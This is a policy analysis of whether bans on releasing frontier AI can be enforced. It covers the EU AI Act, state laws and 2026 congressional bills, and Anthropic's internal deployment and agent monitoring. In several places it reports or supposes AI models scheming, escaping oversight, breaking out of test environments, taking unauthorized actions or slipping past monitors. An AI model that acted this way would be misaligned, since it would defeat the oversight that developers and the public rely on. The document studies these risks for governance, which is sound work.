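# Allowing AI research while restricting release: can the line be enforced?

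## What does it mean to allow AI research but restrict release?

A general-purpose AI model or system can do a wide range of tasks, unlike one built for a single task such as reading number plates. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and a small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them. Governments have begun to regulate these models, mainly at the point where a company offers one to customers. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared American and European frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that the rules focused mainly on systems used by people outside the company.

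Under some proposals, companies and universities could keep studying and building general-purpose AI, and the law would limit only its release, meaning any step that makes a model available to someone outside the organisation that developed it. The idea also has supporters inside the industry. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at the two companies over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and keep them for internal deployment, meaning use within the organisation that developed them. Some of the people involved wanted to go further and stop training new models.

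Whether anyone could enforce such a rule depends first on what "research" and "release" cover, and a model passes through several stages between the two.

### One model from experiment to release

Work on a frontier model starts with small experiments. Researchers train cheap models to find out which data and methods work, and hardly anyone else uses them. The developer can discard these models, but its staff keep what they learned.

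The main training run comes next and sets the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model to produce output, which is called inference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one model from this stage onward in unusual detail. The company trained it on public web data, other datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. It saved snapshots during training and also had a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. A developer therefore has several versions of a model by the end of training, and a rule about "the model" has to specify which ones it covers. All of them are still files on the developer's own computers, and the developer can delete them.

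Testing a model overlaps with training it, and can involve giving outsiders access. Anthropic was worried enough by early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. The reviewers wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Under a strict definition, this was already a release because outsiders had access. A ban on all release would need an exception for testers, or it would shut out the people best placed to check a developer's account of its own model.

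Internal deployment of Mythos Preview began on 24 February 2026. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively for the developing organisation. The users may be the same people who tested the model, but they now rely on it for their work. The developer can withdraw the model from its staff in an afternoon. Undoing the model's effects is harder, because the code it wrote is in the company's systems and may have been used to train its successor.

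Internal deployment can last a long time. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its system card was published. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Stix and colleagues note, and Meta used a tool called TestGen-LLM on the software behind Instagram and Facebook but deployed it only internally. Much of the value of AI also now comes from internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research itself, with limited outside oversight.

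Mythos Preview then moved to restricted release, which means release only to chosen outside users, often under conditions. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That makes it a dual-use technology, one with both beneficial and harmful uses, because the same skill can help people patch software or attack it. Anthropic offered access to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity work. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

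Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview, which would have made it available to the public or to any customer willing to pay. A company that does release a model generally usually keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. Researchers call this structured access. Its appeal, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, is that the developer can enforce its policies on use, monitor what customers do and revoke access. The developer cannot take back output that customers already have.

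In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download them and run, alter or copy the model without asking the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement on what safety researchers should work on, describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

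*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. These levels are a good guide to how many people can use a model, but a poorer guide to whether the developer can reverse a release. A developer can shut down a hosted model with a hundred million users, but may not be able to recall weights it sent to one careless partner. Reversibility depends on where the weights are, so a "restricted release" that gives copies of the weights to a few customers is closer to open-weight release, in this respect, than its name suggests.

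### Three versions of the rule

"Allow research, restrict release" can mean at least three different rules. The weakest bans general release but allows everything before it. A stronger one bans all release, so a model may not leave the organisation that built it. The strongest also bans internal deployment beyond experiments, so staff may study the model but not use it for other work.

| Step | Ban on general release | Ban on all release | Ban on release and internal deployment |
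|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, training, in-house testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing by outsiders | Yes | Only with an exception | Only with an exception |
| Internal deployment | Yes | Yes | No, beyond experiments |
| Restricted release | Yes | No | No |
| General release, including open weights | No | No | No |

Suppose a company has trained a coding model. Four hundred of its engineers use it every day, partly to write the software that will train the next model, and the company also wants to give two banks access. A ban on general release would allow both uses. A ban on all release would keep the model from the banks but let the engineers continue using it. If the ban also covered internal deployment, the engineers would have to stop too, and only the researchers measuring how well the model codes could keep running it.

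The example is close to ordinary practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reported by the start of 2026 that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code, a figure that Kwon and Casper cite. Under a ban on all release, such a company would lose its customers, but its research would not slow down. The strongest version would change how it does research. Two people could both say they want to "allow research but restrict release" and disagree about whether the company's engineers may use the model.

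The boundary is also hardest to draw in the strongest version. If an engineer uses the model to fix a bug, and the company records the model's mistakes in order to improve it, the engineer has both done ordinary work and contributed data to an experiment. A rule that permits experiments needs a way to classify work that is both.

Companies already make separate decisions about developing a model, deploying it internally and releasing it, which is some evidence that a rule could separate them too. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had separately delayed full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened monitoring. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the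 evaluation organisation METR compared twelve companies' written policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development. OpenAI's policy bases its requirements on how dangerous a model is. A model rated "High" needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment, and security controls during development. A model rated "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

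Limits on internal use can also be partial. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei would like legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. Such a wait restricts one use of the model for a fixed time, which is much less than the strongest version of the rule would restrict. Anthropic's current wait is also voluntary, so the company can drop it.

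### Why people want the line at release

Much of the appeal of restricting only release is that research can continue. Scientists could keep investigating how these systems work, and safety researchers would still have the capable models they need to study, sometimes including versions without safeguards that no one would want to sell. Anthropic used its helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in some of its risk assessments, and it intended the findings to inform the release of later models. A ban on training would have prevented that work. Restricting release also has political appeal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". People who agree, but still worry about what the public might do with the strongest models, will naturally want to limit release instead.

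The line is also familiar from other products: a company can usually build what it likes in its own workshop and is regulated only when it tries to sell the result. Kwon and Casper trace current AI rules to this model. They say it assumes that development and deployment happen at different times, that the risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin at market entry. They think these assumptions fit internal deployment badly. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because regulators step in much earlier in the most dangerous industries. American drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing starts, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

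A general release is also easier for a regulator to observe. Customers complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors examine it closely, so the regulator can learn a lot without the developer's help. A restricted release probably offers much less of this information, because only a few partners use the model and they are bound by contract. The public has a detailed record of Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to publish a system card, which the company says it had never done before for a model it was not making generally available.

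None of these attractions means that unreleased models are safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company can fully comply with a ban on release while the danger from its internal models grows.

### Four conditions for enforcing it

For any version of the rule to be enforceable, lawmakers must be able to define the forbidden activity clearly enough that a developer and an inspector looking at the same facts would usually agree on whether it had occurred. General release already comes close to meeting this standard, but internal deployment does not. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer may gradually move from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI statute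 covers internal deployment at all.

Someone outside the company must also be able to observe a breach. This requires verification, which means using evidence, rather than a party's word, to check that a rule is being kept. Internal use doesn't produce the outward signs that a product launch does, and Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that results. A regulator often needs to know a model's size, abilities and uses to establish that the law applies to it, but has no power to demand those facts until the law applies.

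Detecting a breach is of limited use unless investigators can trace it to someone. This is easy with a hosted service, since the provider is identifiable and bills its customers. Weights that appear on a file-sharing site are harder to trace because they might have come from the developer, a thief or a disgruntled employee, and a stranger may have altered them since. The *Singapore Consensus* lists tools for tracing harmful models to their origin among the things researchers still need to develop.

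Finally, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from a breach. If a developer gains G, the chance that investigators both detect the breach and trace it is p, and the penalty is F, breaking the rule is a losing bet only when p × F is greater than G. With a gain of $1 billion and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $10 billion. Weak observation or tracing therefore raises the penalty a law needs, quite possibly beyond what a court would impose or a company could pay. The gain can also be time. Lotz quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that secretly kept using a forbidden model would gain that sort of time. For open-weight release, the penalty can work only as a deterrent, because the weights can't be recalled once they are out.

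## Where do laws and bills draw the line between research and deployment?

Lawmakers have two main ways to separate research from deployment. They can exempt models built for science, or they can impose duties once a specific event occurs, such as a model reaching its first customer. The European Union's AI Act does both. American laws and bills rely almost entirely on events, and they differ on whether use by a company's own staff triggers those duties.

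### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the EU. A "system" is a model plus the software and tools around it, and the company that develops it is its "provider". The Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment, so lawyers have to work out from its definitions whether it is covered.

Under Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act, a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, bases much of its argument on the words "own use". If a company builds a coding system and gives it to its engineers in Dublin, it has supplied the system for its own use. The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between internal and external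 users, and the Act doesn't exclude internal use as such. On this reading, the duties begin when the engineers start using the system, even if the company never sells it.

Moving its computers abroad wouldn't necessarily exempt a developer from the EU AI Act, because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when someone uses their system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a research system that runs outside the EU but produces results for the developer's European staff. A developer that kept both the model and everyone who used its output outside the EU would probably avoid coverage, though, and many frontier developers are American.

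It is harder to argue that the EU AI Act covers an unreleased general-purpose model than an unreleased system that contains one. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who put systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read literally, these clauses put an unreleased frontier model outside the Act.

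Pistillo answers with Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers rarely work with bare weights. They need an interface, access to the company's code and permission to run programs, and adding these makes the model part of a system. Because "own use" counts as putting that system into service, the model inside it counts as being on the market. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover a company's less capable single-purpose systems but not its most capable models.

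This has at least two problems. The same recital exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for "purely internal processes", as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but a company's lawyers would probably use it first. They could argue that the model is a convenience and not essential, because the engineers are able to write code by hand. Anthropic would find that difficult to argue, given how much of its code AI writes, but it would be easier for a company that used its model mainly to summarise meetings.

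The other problem is that a recital has less legal force than an article. EU courts use recitals to interpret a rule but don't let them override it, and Pistillo uses this principle to reject a loose reading of a different recital. A sceptic could apply the same principle to Recital 97.

Guidelines from the European Commission offer a more direct route, since they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But this reading leaves almost no difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo doubts that it fits the natural meaning of the words. Kwon and Casper also think the Act covers most internal deployment, though they describe its key boundaries as untested. They cite an earlier version of Pistillo's commentary for much of this, so their agreement adds little independent support.

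#### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". On Pistillo's narrow reading, which the text supports, the developer must have built the model specifically for science and must use it for nothing else. Recital 25 adds that any other system remains subject to the Act even if people use it for research. A general-purpose model that both helps chemists and writes advertisements doesn't qualify.

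The Act doesn't define "scientific", but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction based on scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research happens in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant.

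Applied to AI, this test would count work on "model organisms" as science. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden backdoor, so they can study it safely. Much of the research that reverse-engineers how models compute their answers would also qualify. For example, OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the computations easier to disentangle. Research on using the company's chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

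The analogy with chemicals has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. A scientific project can be enormous. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is plainly scientific, and one of its most famous papers has about 3,000 authors. If scale can't settle whether a project is science, the test depends on purpose alone, and one piece of work can have several purposes. A new learning method might begin as a scientific question and become the basis of next year's commercial model. Michèle Finck, another legal scholar, has compared the exemption with the EU's data protection law, which describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded research and technological development. A company that wanted a wide exemption would surely cite that law instead of REACH.

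This uncertainty leaves room for regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under the lighter of two rules. The legal scholar Liane Colonna asked in the title of an article whether the Act's research exemption was a mechanism for such arbitrage. One possible opening is the phrase "AI systems or AI models" in Article 2(6). Suppose a developer builds a system solely for science around its ordinary commercial model. Pistillo leaves open whether that system would be exempt. If it were, a developer could build a separate system for each research team and keep a lot of commercially useful work outside the Act.

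Article 2(8) uses timing instead. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service, even if the work is aimed at a product. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, so a developer can't claim the exclusion for trying out an unfinished system on the public. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers everything else before deployment, including the main training run and the further training that follows it.

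The bigger uncertainty is when this protection ends, because the Act's text doesn't make clear whether "own use" includes internal deployment. If it does, the protection ends when staff start to use the system in their work. Otherwise, it could last until the system has its first customer, and a model that never has one could remain "in development" indefinitely. A rule that permits research and restricts release would work very differently under these two readings.

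#### What the regulator receives

If the Act covers a model, its developer has duties before anyone outside the company can use it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, requires signatories to assess the gravest risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They may continue developing the model only if they themselves judge those risks acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that each signatory sets its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk.

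The code's most detailed documents are its Model Reports, which contain test results and describe what a model can do. A developer must produce one when it places a model on the market. For internal models, Kwon and Casper say, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety processes and any reports of serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with their own reading of Recital 97. If a model counts as placed on the market once a company builds it into an internal system, the company should have to produce a Model Report for that model too. A regulator that accepted Pistillo's argument could therefore demand much more information about internal models than Kwon and Casper expect.

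### California and New York

Two American states have laws that mention internal use: California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026 and found their provisions on internal use nearly identical. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, but not if it keeps the model inside the company.

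Large developers have other duties that don't depend on a third party. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". Every quarter they must send regulators a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments. If a serious safety incident happens, the report must state whether it involved internal use.

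Neither law defines "extensively". Most people would say that four hundred engineers who use a coding model every day use it extensively. It is less clear whether the word covers four researchers who let the same model run experiments overnight on ten thousand chips. Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long or how much a company uses a model, how deeply it connects the model to other systems, or how far it relies on the results. A company that wanted to avoid a review could choose whichever measure made its use look least extensive.

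The vagueness of "extensively" may matter less than it seems to, however. The word determines when a developer has to review its risk assessments before using a model internally. The quarterly summaries, as Kwon and Casper describe them, cover internal use without that qualifier. A developer that interpreted the word narrowly might avoid a review, but it couldn't skip the summary on the same grounds.

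The two laws differ more in how a regulator would learn about a developer or an incident:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding developers | No registration | Large developers file with the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
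| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents, and an anonymous channel for reporting | No equivalent protection |
| Geographic limit | None comparable to New York's | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |

New York's registration requirement helps regulators identify the companies they may need to question. A developer must register before it develops a frontier model in the state, so the duty begins well before release. But registration reveals only that the developer exists, not which models it runs internally or what they can do, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check the quarterly summaries in either state.

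Kwon and Casper also point out that internal systems keep changing, a problem that better definitions wouldn't solve. Customers who buy a model want a stable version, but engineers inside the company can retrain the model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or make several variants for different teams. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. Both state laws let the developer set its own criteria for when a change is substantial. The European code leaves a similar judgement to the provider, which must reassess a model when it has reason to think the earlier safety case no longer holds.

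One alternative is for a law to apply once a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls the activity. Another is a numerical limit, such as a cap on the total computation a developer may use to run a model before the law applies. According to Kwon and Casper, criteria based on a system's function fit the risk better but depend on what the company reports, while a numerical limit is easier to verify but will cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones.

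### A federal ban that waits for the model to leave

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the line much closer to release. Congress hasn't enacted it. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI, including classified tests. The results would feed into a plan for Congress, and the text on congress.wiki calls for that plan to include recommendations on standards and licensing.

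As written, the bill covers developers before release. Anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill's ban applies only to deployment, which it defines as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper consider a company that trains a system with 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and uses it only to automate its own research. The company would arguably have to take part in the testing, but if it did not, the deployment ban would never apply because the system never leaves the company's custody.

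The custody test is much easier to apply than the word "extensively", because it is usually clear whether outsiders have gained access. But a ban based on custody doesn't cover many of the situations that the bill's own tests concern. Those tests would check for scheming, loss of control and the ability to escape human oversight, all of which can cause trouble inside the company before any release.

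### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Members of Congress have since proposed stronger legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on whether the main duties for a model begin only once a company is preparing to release it outside the company.

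| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Point at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | In the July version, the start of a large enough training run |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Release, which would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal or external deployment |

MONITOR comes closest of the three to permitting research while restricting release. It would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues don't describe a similar requirement for internal deployment, so a company that failed to get a licence could presumably keep using the model internally. The threat of losing a licence also wouldn't deter a company that never applied for one.

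Whether a bill covers unreleased AI can depend on how it defines a developer. FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. That draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded laboratory that trained powerful models but sold nothing would have fallen outside the definition, which is a serious flaw if the concern is unreleased AI.

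The July bill avoids that problem. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier developer as anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for substantial later modifications. A laboratory with no customers would therefore qualify once it started training a model of that size. Extra duties for larger developers depend on how much they spend on developing AI, not on what they earn from it.

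The July version also seems to have covered more than release. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards and verification by independent organisations. Early coverage helps a regulator by establishing who has to answer questions, but it does little to restrict internal deployment unless specific duties come with it.

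The SAFE AI Act moves the line to internal deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them internally or externally. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would do the verification instead. However, the main blocking power that Hashim and colleagues describe applies to a model's release. The final text would need to make clear whether a failed test would also stop the company's own engineers from using the model.

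The sponsors' statements don't settle the matter. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". That could mean only general release, or it could include use by thousands of employees. Jacobs refers to models that "break out of test environments" and hack other companies. A test at release would come too late to prevent such incidents, because they happen while the model is still being evaluated.

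SAFE would also restrict research directly. It would let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the resources used to develop them. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A company could break such a rule without releasing anything. Some people who support restricting only release will think this goes too far.

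Pressure to draw the line at internal deployment was already growing before SAFE appeared. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate's leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is mainly meant to give the government information. It would have the Commerce Department's AI centre track how AI systems research and develop later models. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

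None of these bills is law, and they may not get far in their present form. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues say that most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. That is long enough for three models in succession to go through an internal deployment as long as GPT-4's before the tests began.

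### What the federal government already checks

Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. The existing arrangement has a much weaker legal basis. President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models a few days before Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appeared in early June. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had completed a testing framework in August but had not published it.

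A voluntary review can still work much like a licence. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to release a model the government objects to, even if the law allows it. But when the review framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell what requirements a model must meet, whether a company is expected to submit models it plans to use only internally, or whether the government treated two companies alike.

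The reviewers' independence is also in question. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such requests make it easier for a company to suspect that politics, not safety, decided whether it could release a model, although they don't show that anyone changed a test result.

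A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Auditors who worked for a developer year-round could in principle see its internal models, which a review just before release might never cover. How much they see will depend on their contracts.

OpenAI proposed its own plan in June. An annotated copy, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discusses a procurement rule under which a company would need to have a model evaluated before selling it to the government. The rule would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it wouldn't forbid them from releasing the model to everyone else, and it wouldn't cover models they don't sell to anyone.

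The Institute for Security and Technology adds that the gate would be only as strong as the federal agency behind it, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. OpenAI's plan assumes a new industry of private assessors, but the institute suggests that the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. The institute says liability for severe harm would give the plan's other obligations consequences, but notes that OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard. Liability probably also has the best chance of any part of the plan of covering internal deployment, because an unreleased model can do severe harm too.

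## What can a developer do with a model it has not released?

A developer can do almost anything with an unreleased model except offer it to customers. Its staff can use the model to write software, run experiments and help build the next model, and the results can leave the company even if the model stays inside. When Stix and colleagues described the dangers of internal deployment in April 2025, the public knew very little about how companies used their internal models. By the end of 2026 the public knew much more, partly because several tests had gone wrong.

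### Why internal models can do more

An internal model may have fewer safeguards than the version a company sells. A commercial model needs filters because some customers want help with crimes, but a company has less reason to filter requests from its own engineers. Staff may also have much more direct access to the model than any customer, and can give it permission to work on the company's code and computers. Stix and colleagues add that other AI systems inside the company may have the same direct access to the model.

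The company can then use the model for its most valuable work, AI research. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. A company that automated part of their work could build a better model sooner, then use that model to automate more of the work. Stix and colleagues think this could produce a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company keeps extending its lead. They expect companies to respond by releasing less, and think some of the most capable systems might only ever be used inside the company.

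They focus on two dangers, the first of which is loss of control. If a company uses a scheming model (one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend) for AI research, the model gains access to the code and computers that will produce its successors. It might even take over some of the safety research that was supposed to detect scheming. The second danger is that a company whose AI improved very quickly in secret could gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before a government noticed.

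A ban on release would remove neither danger and might make both worse, because internal use would become the only way to earn a return on an expensive model.

Much of this was conjecture in 2025. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence on whether companies used internal systems with little scrutiny. Their prediction that companies would release less has held up only partly. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but later released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Selling models still helps pay for the next one. The prediction that companies would use their models to automate AI research has held up much better.

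Stix and colleagues recommended several layers of protection, in case any one of them failed. A company would test a model for scheming before using it internally and give staff different levels of access depending on what they needed. One team would oversee internal deployment day to day, with a separate board above it. The company would also tell selected government agencies what its internal systems could do, and plan with them for emergencies.

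### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the computers and overseeing training. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code.

Research is harder to hand over because it involves judging what to try next. Anthropic tested this by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Models can also work for longer without help. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16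 hours, close to the longest its tests could measure.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, from broad to narrow. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the results on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude counted as leading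 at AL4, where AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

The 26 per cent figure has weaknesses. Claude investigated the work and graded it, so the same mistakes could affect both steps. The sample came from written records, which probably miss decisions made in conversation. The steep rise since February may also overstate how much Claude improved. If Claude was already collaborating on most tasks, a modest improvement could move many of them across the threshold for "led" at about the same time.

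Claude's share of the progress may also differ from the share of the work it leads. Deciding which of two training runs to pay for might take one afternoon and matter more than a month of debugging. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, Claude's part took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the speed. The real figure could be higher, since AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or lower, since Claude's tasks do take time. Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

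A company's estimates of its own automation warrant some caution. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought the survey offered little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them. Work records are a better basis than impressions, but Anthropic still chose the method, and the outside evaluators it planned to bring in would be better placed to check the result.

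The September figures also give some idea of how closely Anthropic supervises its internal agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. One monitor checks actions before they happen. In August it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家, which is roughly 21,000 or more actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer, about one in 2,000.

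This is much more supervision than Stix and colleagues could cite in 2025. The low rate of blocked actions is hard to interpret, though, because it could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. The monitoring has also had gaps. The August risk report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The blogger thezvi discusses this case in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

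### Effects outside the company

Anthropic's (2026) system card for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes a "striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous frontier model. Anthropic had already been using Mythos Preview internally for six weeks. During that time, its engineers could work with a much stronger model than their customers had, and the public had no official account of it. If a six-week delay harms a company as much as Amodei says, six weeks of exclusive use of a new model is presumably a substantial advantage.

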